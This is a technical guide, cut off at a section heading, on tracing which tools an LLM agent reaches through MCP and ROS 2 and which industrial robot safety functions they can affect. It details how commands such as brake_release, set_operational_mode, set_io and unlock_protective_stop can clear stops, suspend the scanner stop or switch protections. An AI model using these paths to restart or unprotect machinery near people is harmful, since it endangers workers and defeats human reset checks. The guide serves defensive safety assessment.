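# Mapping an AI agent's tools against a robot's safety functions

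## What the map shows and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function the agent may call, such as one that moves a robot arm or reads a battery level. Engineers have begun to connect agents to robots, and robots that work near people have safety functions to protect them. These functions stop an arm when somebody comes too close, keep it below a set speed, and hold it still after a stop until somebody resets it. Some of the agent's tools can reach these safety functions, usually through several layers of software from different makers, and a tool's name doesn't reliably show which functions it reaches.

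The map is a table with a row for each tool and a column for each safety function. It shows which safety functions the agent could affect by calling any of its tools, in any order and with any arguments. It doesn't cover how likely the agent is to make a given call, because an engineer who has to approve a robot cell first needs to know what the agent can affect.

### From the model to the robot

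Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent. MCP's development kits had passed 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, describes how a model calls tools. The client, which is the program that runs the model, requests a list of tools from the server. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that defines the tool's parameters. The model reads the entries, picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The client sends the call, the server runs the function, and the result goes back to the model, which decides what to do next. The specification calls this "model-controlled".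 It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call but does not require it, so a robot cell can comply with the protocol while nobody is watching.

Some tools only calculate, but a tool that moves a machine needs a server to pass the call on to it. Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff (2025) call this a gateway server in *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 three tools: one looked up drilling speeds, one ran a real drilling station, and one sent a mobile robot to carry workpieces between stations. Nobody programmed the sequence of tool calls. When the workpiece was at the wrong station, the model sent the robot to fetch it before drilling. When the lookup tool rejected "stainless steel" as a material, the model tried "stainless" instead.

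An error message that would make a human operator stop and think may only prompt an agent to try a variation. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients show such errors to the model so that it can correct the call and retry. This behaviour is useful in a factory, and it is also why the map's question allows for tool calls in any order and with any arguments.

Models also make errors of judgement. In *Spatial and Semantic Reasoning for LLM-Driven Robot Navigation via MCP*, Lee, Park and Kim (2026) told a simulated robot to go to the smallest room, 30 times with each of two models. It succeeded 26 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 28 times with GPT-5.5. In the failures, the model mistook a corridor for a room or misjudged the room sizes. Newer models may well do better, but the map would stay the same because it records what a model can reach, not how well it judges.

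Between the MCP server and the robot there is usually ROS 2, a widely used robot middleware. ROS 2 programs exchange data in four ways:

- A topic is a named channel. One program publishes messages on it, such as joint positions, and any program that subscribes receives them.
- A service is a single request with a reply, such as "release the brakes".
- An action is a longer job that reports progress and that the caller can cancel, such as driving to a station.
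- A parameter is a setting of a running program, which other programs can read and often change.

An MCP server may offer a handful of narrow tools built on these, or it may expose all of ROS 2. The open-source *ROS MCP Server* exposes all of it and lets the model discover which topics and services a robot has. Its developers have connected it to a production industrial robot, where Claude worked out the robot's custom message types and tested the gripper with only the technicians' manuals as guidance.

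A driver is software that turns ROS 2 calls into commands for one maker's robot. ROS's *Dashboard client* lists the services that the driver for Universal Robots arms offers for starting, stopping and recovering the arm, including `brake_release`, `restart_safety` and `set_operational_mode`. The driver sends each call over the network to the arm's dashboard server, which accepts short text commands. People traditionally did this work at the teach pendant, the handheld panel that comes with the arm. The driver also includes a helper program, described in ROS's *Robot state helper*, that can start the robot and release the brakes with nobody at the pendant.

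### Safety functions and the safety controller

The international standard ISO 12100 defines a safety function as a function of a machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Apfeld, Hauke and Otto (2015), in *The SISTEMA Cookbook 6*, break the definition into an event that triggers the function, a reaction that makes the machine safe, and the dangerous part that the reaction acts on. For example, "When someone enters the watched area, the arm stops" includes all three.

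The safety controller consists of the parts of the control system that carry out safety functions, and it is separate from the parts that run the robot's program. It takes signals from devices such as door switches, emergency stop buttons and laser scanners, and it can stop the motors whatever the program, the driver or the agent is doing. Makers build and assess it to a far higher standard than ordinary software. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* lists a probability of dangerous failure below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for each safety function, or less than one dangerous failure in about 630 years of continuous running.

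The software above it has no such rating, and the law may not treat it as safety equipment. The European Union's Machinery Regulation counts software as a safety component only if its maker designed or intended it to fulfil a safety function. An MCP server that only passes calls along does not seem to qualify, even if one of those calls restarts the safety system.

The two most important kinds of stop are the emergency stop and the protective stop. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing the red button. On a Universal Robots arm, the joints brake under control and the power then goes off. A safety function triggers a protective stop without a human decision, for example when a scanner detects somebody. The arm halts but can keep its power, and it can resume after a reset. ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, has a separate clause for each kind of stop and another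 for resets (ISO, 2025).

Universal Robots, the arm's maker, calls ISO's "protective stop" a "safeguard stop", according to its *Safety FAQ*. The company keeps "protective stop" for stops that are not safety-related, such as when the robot controller halts the arm close to one of its limits. These are called "UR protective stops" here. The driver's `unlock_protective_stop` service releases a UR protective stop, so anyone who maps it by name alone will put it in the wrong column. Nothing in its documentation suggests that it can clear a stop triggered by a scanner.

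### How a sound safety controller can still let a person get hurt

The failure rate above concerns faults: a broken wire, a stuck relay, a processor error. It has no bearing on whether a command was a good idea. Suppose the arm exceeds a safety limit. The safety controller stops it and cuts the power, as it should. Universal Robots' *Stop recovery* then gives the steps for getting it going again: close the warning, restart the safety system, power on, release the brakes, play the program. Once somebody has enabled the dashboard server and put the robot in remote control mode, a computer elsewhere on the network can send all of these commands. (Arms that use PROFIsafe, a safety-rated industrial network, need a separate acknowledgement as well.)

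Universal Robots' *Dashboard Server Remote Control Interface e-Series* tells users to always make sure a restart is acceptable before sending the restart command, and recommends checking the error log first. Whoever sends the command must make that check, because the safety controller has no input that shows whether a technician has since reached in to free a jammed part. If the controller receives a valid command in a state that permits a restart, it restarts and the arm is ready to move again, without any component having failed.

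Mode commands raise the same problem. Some protections apply only in manual mode, when people work close to the arm, and others may apply only in automatic mode. The dashboard server accepts a command that switches between the two. Universal Robots intended it for devices such as network key-card readers, and warns that the device should be near the robot. A person using a card reader there can see the arm, but an agent can send the same command from another building. After that, nobody can change the mode at the pendant until another command returns control to it.

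The emergency stop is harder for an agent to undo, because a person has to release the button by hand. Universal Robots provides network commands for the rest of the recovery, so an agent could then release the brakes and start the program while that person is still standing beside the arm.

### The example cell and a first map

The examples use one imaginary cell. A Universal Robots e-Series arm on a mobile base loads and unloads parts at a machine. A safety laser scanner on the base monitors a protective field, the area around the robot that should stay clear of people, and is wired to the arm's safety inputs. An agent runs the job through an MCP server and the ROS 2 driver. The commands come from the published documentation, but the wiring and settings are assumptions, and a real cell would have more tools and safety functions.

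The map below covers three tools, each of which passes its call straight to the driver. One of them, `set_io`, switches the arm's ordinary electrical outputs on and off. The last column covers the enabling function, which lets the arm move in manual mode only while somebody holds a special switch half-squeezed, and stops it if they let go or squeeze it fully. Each filled cell gives the effect, which is what the tool can do to the safety function, and the gate, which is a condition that must hold for the tool to have that effect. The possible effects are read, trigger, clear, select, change, suspend and feed.

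| Tool | Emergency stop | Protective stop from the scanner | Enabling function |
|---|---|---|---|
| `brake_release` | **Clear**, final steps only: frees the brakes after the stop. Gates: a person has released the button; remote control mode is on. | No path found | No path found |
| `set_operational_mode` | No path found | **Suspend**: the argument "manual" takes this stop out of force. Gate: the integrator set it to act in automatic mode only. | **Select**: the argument "automatic" makes the function inactive. Gate: the cell has no mode switch on its safety inputs. |
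| `set_io` | No path found | **Clear**: sends a reset signal. Gate: wires run from ordinary outputs to the safety reset input. | No path found |

The middle row shows why arguments matter. Universal Robots lets an integrator who has connected an enabling switch limit the scanner's stop to automatic mode, so that a technician can work inside the protective field while holding the switch. The agent can then choose which of the two protections is in force by setting the mode. If it switches to automatic while the technician is inside the field, the scanner should take over and hold the arm still. If the technician is leaning in from a spot the field does not cover, neither protection applies, and the technician is protected mainly by the arm's own limits on speed and force.

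The path in the bottom row does not appear in any software documentation. The driver can set outputs, according to Universal Robots' feature list, and the safety controller accepts a reset when the signal on its reset input goes from low to high. Whether an output is connected to that input depends on how this cell was wired. Someone may have connected them to avoid walking to the reset button. An assessor can find out from the wiring diagram or by opening the cabinet. "No path found" therefore means only that nobody has found one yet, and its reliability depends on how thorough the search was.

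The analyst lists the safety functions, lists the agent's tools, then traces the paths between them and tests those paths on the machine. To analyse the hazards, the analyst uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find commands that are unsafe in a given context, attack-surface analysis to find ways an outsider could misuse the system, and fault trees to find combinations of events that defeat a protection. The analyst then decides which tools to grant, and repeats the work when the software changes. Machine builders already list safety functions as part of risk assessment, and the three methods are well established. Listing an agent's tools, tracing them to safety functions and granting them according to what they can reach are adaptations, mostly of ordinary software inventory and access control. No standard procedure seems to exist for the whole task.

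## Listing the robot's safety functions and how a command can affect each

The map's columns come from a list of the cell's safety functions. No single document contains the whole list, so the analyst compiles it from the risk assessment, the makers' tables of safety functions, a printout of the safety configuration and the wiring drawings.

### Where the list comes from

Each safety function should trace back to a hazard in the risk assessment. Under ISO 12100, designers remove hazards by design where they can, guard against those that remain, and leave only the rest to warnings and training. Safety functions belong to the guarding step. The assessment's wording is often too loose to use. Apfeld and colleagues start with a lathe that stops when somebody opens a safety door, and refine the description in stages until it specifies that, in automatic mode, opening the front door brings the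 feed axis to a controlled stop within 800 milliseconds. The rear door and the spindle each have their own entry. These separate entries are useful in the map when a tool can affect one of the functions and not the others.

A maker's table shows what the robot can do, and the configuration printout shows which functions the integrator enabled and with what values. Neither shows what each safety input or output is wired to. Universal Robots' *ActiNav* (2020), a guide to adding a Keyence laser scanner to a bin-picking station, connects the scanner's safety outputs to the arm's stop inputs. The signal that switches the arm to its reduced limits comes from two auxiliary outputs, which the guide configures among the scanner's non-safety settings. The arm's printout would show a safety input in both cases. The guide also sets the auxiliary outputs to report detection in the inner protection zone,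 although it says elsewhere that the outer warning zone switches the limits. Anyone who followed the guide would have to test each zone to find out which one switches them.

The robot standards help catch omissions. ISO 10218-1 covers the robot as its maker sells it, and ISO 10218-2 covers the finished application. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an annex to Part 2 now lists almost every conceivable safety function of a robot application. The emergency stop, the protective stop and reduced speed are mandatory, while the enabling function is mandatory only under certain conditions. Counting functions is a poor test of completeness because published counts differ. Universal Robots finds 15 in the 2025 edition of Part 1, while Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* puts the number above 20.

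CEN's *Robotics* (2025) and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) also exclude from their scope hazards that arise because an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. For the example cell, the analyst therefore also needs the base maker's table and ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks.

### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of a safety function from performance level (PL) a, the lowest, to PL e. Each level covers a range of probabilities of a dangerous failure per hour, meaning a failure that leaves the function unable to protect anyone. The examples below come from MiR's *Safety functions overview*, which describes a mobile robot, and from the draft of the 2025 robot standards that Nelson Shea presented in *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011* (2022).

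| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per hour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Reset, in the draft standard |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Restart button on the MiR robot |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Mode key on the MiR robot |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Protective field switching on the MiR robot |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | None in either source |

The performance level (PL) depends on the failure rate, the structure of the circuit and the circuit's ability to detect its own faults. MiR gives its overspeed stop only PL c, although the stop's failure rate of 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ is within the band for PL d. In a category 3 structure, no single fault can disable the function. The 2011 robot standards required PL d and category 3 for almost all safety functions. According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2 now has a default for each function, such as PL c for the emergency stop and PL d for the protective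 stop, and a designer can depart from it after a fuller risk assessment.

Functions that let a machine move again tend to have lower performance levels (PL) than functions that stop it. In the draft Nelson Shea presented, a protective stop needs PL d, the interlock that prevents a restart needs PL b, and the reset needs only PL a. This makes some sense, since a broken reset button usually leaves the machine stopped.

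### Stops

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0** removes power at once, and friction or the brakes bring the machine to rest.
- **Category 1** uses the motors to bring the machine to rest and then removes their power.
- **Category 2** uses the motors to bring the machine to rest and leaves the power on, so that they can hold it in position.

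An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. The Universal Robots arm uses category 1, while MiR uses category 0 with spring-applied brakes on the wheels, so the emergency stop buttons behave differently in a cell with both machines. The arm's other stops vary in category. The scanner's protective stop is category 2, and the arm makes a category 1 or 0 stop if it exceeds a safety limit or develops a fault.

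The work needed to restart the arm depends on the stop category. After a category 2 stop, the arm still has power, and a Universal Robots arm also keeps its planned path, so a single reset may be enough to restart it. After a category 0 or 1 stop, a person or program must first restore power and release the brakes.

Every stop also needs enough room. Stopping distance grows with speed and load. An integrator can limit stopping time and distance, which makes the arm slow down in advance.

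The 2025 standards add a safety function called "normal stop" for ordinary stops, such as at the end of a shift. It should not release the load by accident, and IBF Solutions notes that it should also reduce misuse of the emergency stop. It belongs on the list because an agent will need a way to stop the arm routinely.

### Reset and restart

A reset protects a person who is still within reach after the cause of a stop has gone. Apfeld and colleagues explain that a machine should not leave its safe state until the triggering event is over, and that some machines also need a deliberate manual reset. This is typically needed where a person can walk through a door and close it behind them, because the switch then signals that the door is closed while the person is still inside. A scanner has the same problem if someone can stand outside its field but close to the arm.

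Under ISO 13849-1, a person must perform a manual reset deliberately on a separate, hand-operated device, from a place outside the danger zone with a clear view into it. The reset may work only when the safety functions are in order, and it must not start any movement, which takes a separate command. These conditions ensure that someone looks into the danger zone before the machine can move. A tool that can signal the reset input, like `set_io` in the first map, bypasses that check.

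According to Universal Robots, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires a safety-rated restart interlock, which holds the machine still until it receives a reset. The interlock depends on how the reset input is wired and whether reset is set to manual or automatic. With automatic reset, the robot resumes once the scanner's field is clear. MiR's robot waits two seconds before resuming, and the Keyence scanner guide also uses automatic reset. In this mode an agent has no reset to send, but anything that makes the field appear clear will also restart the robot.

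### Holding brakes

Brakes in an arm's joints keep it from falling when the motors have no power. Springs usually apply the brakes and electricity keeps them released, so they engage when the power is cut. Hyundai Robotics' *Safety Functions* describes a safety circuit that cuts power to the motors and the brakes together. Any category 0 or 1 stop therefore ends with the brakes on. So does a power failure, which Apfeld and colleagues treat as a foreseeable operating state rather than a fault.

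Applying power releases the brakes, usually as part of the start-up sequence that `brake_release` completes. Whether they hold depends on their condition and the weight they carry. The 2022 draft of the robot standards required a way to test them, and the requirements become stricter where people may stand beneath a part that could drop.

"Brake release" can also mean different things on different robots. On a Universal Robots arm, the motors take over the load as the brakes open. On the MiR robot, a switch on the body frees the wheels, and turning it triggers a category 0 stop. The list entry should therefore record what holds the load after release.

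### Speed, force and space limits

The safety configuration of a Universal Robots arm includes limits on the position and speed of each joint, the speed and force of the tool, momentum, power, and stopping time and distance. Up to eight invisible planes can block off parts of the workspace. These limits reduce the harm from a collision or keep the arm away from people. When the arm approaches or exceeds a limit, some slow it down and others stop it. After a violation, someone has to correct the cause and go through the restart sequence.

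Most of these functions have two sets of values, normal and reduced. The arm changes to the reduced set when it reaches a chosen plane, or within half a second of a signal on a safety input. Universal Robots stresses that this change is "a means of parameterization of safety functions", not a safety function itself. The change affects nine functions, so a tool that can reach that safety input has an effect in nine columns of the map.

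A password protects the values. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that using values other than those the risk assessment calls for can fail to reduce risks enough. The Keyence guide tells users to replace the scanner's factory password, 1111, with the arm's safety password. This removes an easily guessed password, but anyone who learns the shared one can then change the settings on both devices.

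### Protective field selection

A mobile robot needs more room to stop when it drives faster, so a single protective field would be either too short at speed or too long in a narrow aisle. MiR's *Field switching and Personnel detection* describes how the robot changes fields as it drives:

1. The safety system holds several predefined fields, each for a range of speeds and directions.
2. Encoders on the motors measure how fast the robot is moving and which way it is turning.
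3. The field-switching function activates the matching field. Faster driving brings a longer field, a turn bends it towards the inside, and a payload makes it larger.
4. The scanners look for anything wider than about 70 mm inside the active field.
5. If they find something, the robot makes a protective stop, which should end before the robot has travelled the length of the field.
6. The robot resumes when the field has been clear for at least two seconds.

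An invented example shows why the field must match the robot's speed. If a robot takes time *t* to react and then brakes at a rate *a* from speed *v*, its stopping distance is *d = vt + v²/2a*. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1.5 m/s², it needs about 0.18 m to stop from 0.5 m/s and 1.05 m from 1.5 m/s. The integrator therefore approves a 0.4 m field for slow driving and a 1.3 m field for fast driving.

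Suppose the short field is active while the robot drives at 1.5 m/s, and the scanner detects a person 0.4 m ahead. The robot covers 0.3 m before its brakes act, has 0.1 m left, and hits the person at about 1.4 m/s. A comparison with the configuration printout would show no discrepancy, because both fields are still as the integrator approved them. Switching to a smaller field can also end a stop. If the robot has stopped because a person is standing 0.8 m away, inside the long field, switching to the short field leaves the active field clear, and a robot with automatic reset drives on.

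MiR takes the speed from the encoders and rates the switching function at PL d, so other software has little opportunity to interfere. In other installations, an ordinary controller may choose the field through input wires or network messages, and a tool may be able to reach that controller. Some robots can also mute their fields temporarily. On MiR's robots, muting activates a speed monitor that triggers a category 0 stop if either drive wheel exceeds 0.3 m/s. Even the correct field does not fully protect people. MiR warns that its fields do not account for people's feet and asks for safety shoes.

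### Operating mode

Changing the operating mode can swap one protection for another, as it does with the scanner's stop and the enabling function in the first map. Apfeld and colleagues note that an enabling switch alone would not usually reduce the risk enough, so the work also needs a safety function that limits the machine's movement. For robots, the speed limit is 250 mm/s. Exactly one mode must be active at any time, and the mode should change only when somebody intends to change it.

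ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes the mode selector as a switch that locks in each position, such as a key switch, or a substitute such as an access code. The draft that Nelson Shea presented separated selecting a mode from activating it, and required only activation to be a safety function, at PL d. An ordinary screen or network command could therefore select the wrong mode, and the safety system would reliably activate it.

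On the MiR robot, turning the mode key triggers a category 0 stop, and somebody has to press the restart button before the robot can drive again. On a Universal Robots arm without a mode switch on its safety inputs, the user interface determines the mode, and a password for changing it is optional. The stricter 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires safety-rated switching between automatic and manual modes and allows only one source of control at a time. Universal Robots plans to certify its products to that edition by January 2027, after which outside programs will need explicit permission to command the arm, and an operator will always be able to use the teach pendant to take back control.

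### The seven effects

For each function on the list, the analyst asks how a command could affect it. There are seven possible effects, and their names were chosen for this method rather than taken from a standard.

| Effect | What the command does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Reports the function's state and alters nothing | Ask whether the scanner is holding the arm still |
| Trigger | Brings about the function's reaction | Drive towards a pallet until the scanner stops the base |
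| Clear | Ends the reaction, or removes an obstacle to restarting | Send a reset after a protective stop |
| Select | Chooses among approved settings | Switch from reduced to normal limits |
| Change | Alters an approved setting | Raise the tool's speed limit from 250 to 1,000 mm/s |
| Suspend | Takes the function out of force for a time | Mute a protective field while the base docks |
| Feed | Supplies data on which the function relies | Report a 2 kg payload when the gripper holds 8 kg |

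Triggering a stop is usually harmless, but it can leave somebody pinned under an arm that no longer moves. Frequent stops also give staff a reason to bypass the protection that causes them.

"Feed" takes the most research because manuals seldom explain where a safety function gets its data. Payload clearly matters on the MiR base, because the fields grow with it and the robot stops within its field only if the payload's weight, its centre of mass and the floor's grip are within specification. It is uncertain whether payload also feeds the arm's safety functions. Universal Robots lists monitoring of payload mass and centre of gravity among its safety functions, but the function table in the manual for the same arms has no such entry. Neither source explains whether the safety controller uses the payload that an ordinary program sets. The analyst should record a possible feed path and ask the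 maker about the software version in the cell.

### The list for the example cell

This version assumes that the base works like MiR's, that the arm needs a manual reset after a scanner stop, and that nobody has connected a mode switch.

| Safety function | Trigger and reaction | What clears it | Settings and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: emergency stop | Red button; category 1 | A person releases the button; power and brakes follow | Wiring of any extra buttons |
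| Arm: protective stop from the scanner | Person in the field; category 2 | Clear field, then a reset | Active field; automatic mode only |
| Arm: reset of that stop | Signal on the reset input; permits movement | Nothing to clear | Wiring of the input |
| Arm: speed, force and space limits | Arm nears or exceeds a value; slows or stops | Correct the cause, then restart | Limit values; normal or reduced set; possibly payload |
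| Arm: enabling function | Switch released or fully squeezed in manual mode; category 2 | Half-squeeze the switch | Operating mode |
| Arm: mode activation | Choice of a mode; changes which functions apply | Choice of another mode | User interface or network command |
| Arm: holding brakes | Loss of power; brakes close | Power, then brake release | Brake condition; load |
| Base: emergency stop | Red button or outside signal; category 0 | Release the button, press restart | Wiring of the outside signal |
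| Base: personnel detection | Person in the field; protective stop | Two seconds with a clear field | Active field; payload; floor grip |
| Base: field switching | Change of speed or direction; new field | Nothing to clear | Motor encoders; payload |
| Base: speed monitor | Wheel above 0.3 m/s while fields are muted; category 0 | Press restart | Muting state |

We still need to confirm from the wiring drawings whether the arm's red button also stops the base. If it does not, pressing it may stop the arm but leave the base moving.

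### How a list goes wrong

A tool could weaken the base's personnel detection while its laser scanners work perfectly, because the base can mute the several fields in which the scanners detect people. Some analysts would miss this because they list devices instead of safety functions. With "laser scanner" as a single entry, they would ask whether any tool can switch the scanner off, find that none can, and move on.

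Resets are easy to leave out of the list because they don't stop anything, and the layout of a manufacturer's table can make them easier to miss. Universal Robots numbers its safety functions from SF1 to SF20 but doesn't number the reset, reduced-limits and mode switch inputs. A list that follows the numbering will omit these three inputs, where a command is most likely to clear a stop or select a mode or set of limits.

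The opposite error is to count ordinary software limits as safety functions. For example, an MCP server may refuse speeds above 0.5 m/s, a navigation program may keep the base out of an aisle, and a slider on the pendant slows the arm. Ordinary control and safety functions can be hard to tell apart even within a single event. When a Universal Robots arm exceeds its force limit, the stop is a safety function, but the small backward movement that relieves the pressure is not, because it comes from the standard controller. The analyst can check which component enforces a limit and whether the component's maker states a performance level for it. An ordinary software limit can still go into the map as a gate, but not as a column.

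## Listing what each tool can call

Each row of the map needs an inventory of everything the tool can call, from the server's code down to the commands that reach the robot, because a tool's name may not show everything it can do. For example, ROSClaw (2026), a community project, publishes an MCP server for Universal Robots arms that can release the brakes, but searching its tool names for "brake" finds nothing. The agent releases the brakes by calling `robot_power_control` with the argument "brake_release".

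### The inventory procedure

The procedure adapts ordinary software inventory and has four steps:

1. Export the tool definitions from every server the agent can use.
2. Find the code that runs when the agent calls each tool.
3. List every interface that code can call, such as ROS 2 services, topics, actions and parameters, network ports, files and other programs.
4. List what the driver sends to the robot when a program calls each interface.

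The tool definitions should come from the servers running in the cell, because published lists go out of date. The directory site Glama lists 17 tools for *ROS MCP Server*, none of which is for setting parameters. The server's September 2026 release can also set parameters and call actions.

An MCP server's export also leaves out the tools built into the client. *ROS MCP Server* works with Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which are coding agents that can run shell commands on the computer they run on. The analyst has to find the built-in tools in the client's settings.

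A tool's description is only text written for the model, so the analyst needs to read the code installed in the cell. In ROSClaw's server, most calls go through the ur_rtde library to the arm's own network ports, but gripper calls go through a different file to a different port. An analyst who traced `move_joint` and assumed the other tools worked the same way would miss the gripper, which can drop a part.

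When an argument decides what a tool calls, the inventory should cover every value the code accepts, including network addresses, which are easy to overlook. ROSClaw's `connect_robot` takes one, and so does `set_websocket_ip` on the older *ROS MCP Server* list. Either tool could connect the agent to a different robot on the same network, so the inventory has to include every robot the server's computer can reach.

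A driver can also do more than the name of its service suggests. According to ROS, the Universal Robots driver's `brake_release` service powers the arm on first if it is off. The inventory for the three tools in the first map looks like this:

| Tool | Interface in the driver | What reaches the robot | Still to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `brake_release` | Dashboard service of the same name | `brake release`; the arm also powers on if it was off | Which stops leave the arm in a state that accepts it |
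| `set_operational_mode` | Dashboard service of the same name | `set operational mode`, with "manual" or "automatic" | Whether the cell has a mode switch on its safety inputs |
| `set_io` | Service for ordinary outputs | A new value for one output | Where the wire from each output leads |

### A general server and a dedicated one

*ROS MCP Server* reaches the robot through rosbridge, a program that lets outside software use ROS over a network connection. Its `call_service` tool takes a service's name, its type and the request data. Glama, which also grades tool definitions, found that the schema describes none of these inputs, so a reader can't tell from the definition that the tool can call every service the bridge exposes. If the Universal Robots driver is running, those services can include the whole dashboard client. Of the 17 tools on the older list, 13 only look things up, and `call_service`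 accounts for much of what the other four can do.

The older list had no parameter tool, but this made little difference because an agent with `call_service` could already read and set parameters. In ROS 2, each running program, called a node, normally provides services for doing this. Duits, El Moutaouakil and Malavolta (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?*, counted 12 services in a minimal system of two nodes, or six per node. A simulated robot arm had 40 nodes and 276 services. If each of its nodes has the same six, 240 of the 276 are parameter services. An analyst can set most of these aside quickly, but those that belong to drivers need a closer look.

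ROSClaw's server instead has 35 tools, each with a fixed purpose. Two of them are `unlock_protective_stop` and `restart_safety`. ROSClaw used a conversion program to generate the server from the arm's software library, which may explain why the server includes commands that a loading job would rarely need.

ROSClaw's emergency instructions for a protective stop are "Wait 5s, then call unlock_protective_stop()". Universal Robots' dashboard server requires the five-second delay, and its error message for earlier attempts includes "Always inspect cause of protective stop before unlocking". ROSClaw's instructions omit that inspection. The tool releases a UR protective stop, so it belongs with the arm's speed, force and space limits, not in the scanner's column.

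The same instructions offer `stop_motion` as an alternative to pressing the emergency stop button, but the two are not equivalent. A call to `stop_motion` has to get through the server, the library and the network, none of which has a safety rating, so the inventory should list `stop_motion` as a normal stop.

ROSClaw publishes a second server for Universal Robots arms, which connects through ROS 2 rather than directly to the arm. If an entry read only "ROSClaw server", the next person would not know which interfaces to check.

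### Four sources and what they miss

An analyst can learn about interfaces from documentation, source code, a snapshot of the running ROS graph (the network of nodes and their connections) and a scan of network ports. Each of these has different gaps.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Purpose, argument values, warnings | Undocumented interfaces; what this cell has installed |
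| Source code | Interfaces that appear only under certain conditions | Names that a program works out while running; the robot's closed software |
| ROS graph snapshot | Nodes, names and types in this cell | Nodes that are not running at that moment; everything outside ROS |
| Port scan | Network services that answer on each device | Which commands each port accepts; wires |

The documentation for SICK's safety laser scanner driver can mislead readers about which services the driver offers. ROS Index's *sick_safetyscanners2* says "No service files found" under services, but the changelog on the same page lists a new service called `status_overview`, and ROS's *sick_safetyscanners2_interfaces* describes another that returns the scanner's fields. The driver keeps its service definitions in a separate package, which the index entry does not count.

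A graph snapshot would have shown both services if the driver was running. ROS 2's command-line tools can list nodes, topics, services and actions, but the analyst has to request each kind separately. Duits and colleagues left actions out of their study. Leaving them out in the example cell would hide the Universal Robots helper program. According to ROS, the driver starts this program by default. Other software uses it through a single action, `set_mode`. Nodes can also create services at any time, so it helps to take snapshots during start-up, in each operating mode and after a stop.

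A ROS snapshot won't show the ROSClaw server that bypasses ROS, but a port scan will show the ports it uses: 29999 for the dashboard, 30004 for real-time data and 63352 for the gripper. Open ports differ between arms. According to MathWorks, from version 5.10 of PolyScope, the arm's operating software, someone with the administrator password has to enable the dashboard server, the primary interface and the real-time data interface.

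The primary interface offers a second way to release a stop, besides the dashboard. ROS Index lists both, along with real-time data, among the channels in the library that the Universal Robots driver uses. According to ROS's *Changelog for package ur_client_library*, the library has been able to unlock a protective stop through the primary interface since March 2025. Disabling the dashboard server would leave this path open to any tool whose code uses the newer function. Port scans can disrupt older industrial controllers, so it is safest to run them in an empty cell with the arm powered off.

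Differences between the four sources are worth investigating. If a service appears in the code but not in the graph, for example, its node may start only in a mode nobody has tried yet.

### Extracting the ROS graph automatically

Reading the source code by hand takes a long time, and researchers have built programs that do part of it. *Static-time Extraction and Analysis of the ROS Computation Graph* (Santos, Cunha and Macedo, 2019) describes one of them, HAROS. HAROS reads the launch files, which specify the nodes to start, and matches each node to its source code. It then finds the calls that create topics and services, and traces backwards through the code to work out their names. When it can't resolve a name, it inserts a wildcard, and a person can supply a hint.

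HAROS needed seven hints for TurtleBot2, a small research robot, and 13 for a vineyard robot called AgRob V16. Four of those 13 were for a Python program, which HAROS could not read at the time. In *The High-Assurance ROS Framework* (2021), Santos, Cunha and Macedo later put the average at one hint per ten entities. This average measures how much help HAROS needs. It isn't an error rate, because an interface that HAROS misses entirely leaves no wildcard.

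Timperley, Dürschmid and colleagues (2022), in *ROSDiscover*, measured errors more directly. Their program fully worked out 87.37% of 1,306 relevant calls in five robot systems, not counting 29 nodes on which it crashed. They then ran three of the systems and compared the extracted graph with the real one:

| Element | Observed in the running systems | Missed by ROSDiscover | Listed but not observed |
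|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Published topics | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Subscribed topics | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 44 | 4 (9.09%) | 3 (6.82%) |

The misses came from plugins and libraries that the systems loaded while running. Finding all eight services is somewhat reassuring, since most commands that clear a stop or change a mode are services, but the sample is small. A program that misses 30% of services would still find all eight about 6% of the time (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058). The researchers also had to model 15 nodes by hand.

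Timperley and colleagues wanted to find configuration mistakes, and an extractor that misses one element in eleven can still find many of them. Such an extractor is less suitable as the only source for the map, because a missed element could be the service that releases the brakes.

HAROS and ROSDiscover produced these figures on ROS 1, the predecessor of ROS 2. *Towards LLM-Assisted Architecture Recovery for Real-World ROS 2 Systems* (Briechle, Chanchad and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reconstruct a ROS 2 system in which two robot arms take apart toy-brick constructions. Everything in the reconstructed system diagram was correct, and it contained 95% of what it should have. The system had only ten nodes, about 1,500 lines of Python and a single launch file. The study also left out the subsystem that connects to the controllers of the arms, grippers, sensors and conveyor belts,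 which is the most important part for a map of safety functions.

Newer tools make it easy to produce a first draft of the list. *ROS 2 Inspector*, for example, scans a ROS 2 workspace and exports what it finds as a table or a data file. Language models can answer questions about such a list, but they make mistakes. Duits and colleagues gave nine models a description of a running graph and got 300 wrong answers out of 11,070. All but three of the wrong answers were about whether two nodes exchange messages, which is close to what an analyst tracing a path needs to know. A short script that follows the connections in the exported file would be more dependable than a language model.

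All of these extractors cover only ROS. They can show that a tool reaches the dashboard client, but someone still has to read the driver to find out what the client sends to the arm.

### The interfaces of three drivers

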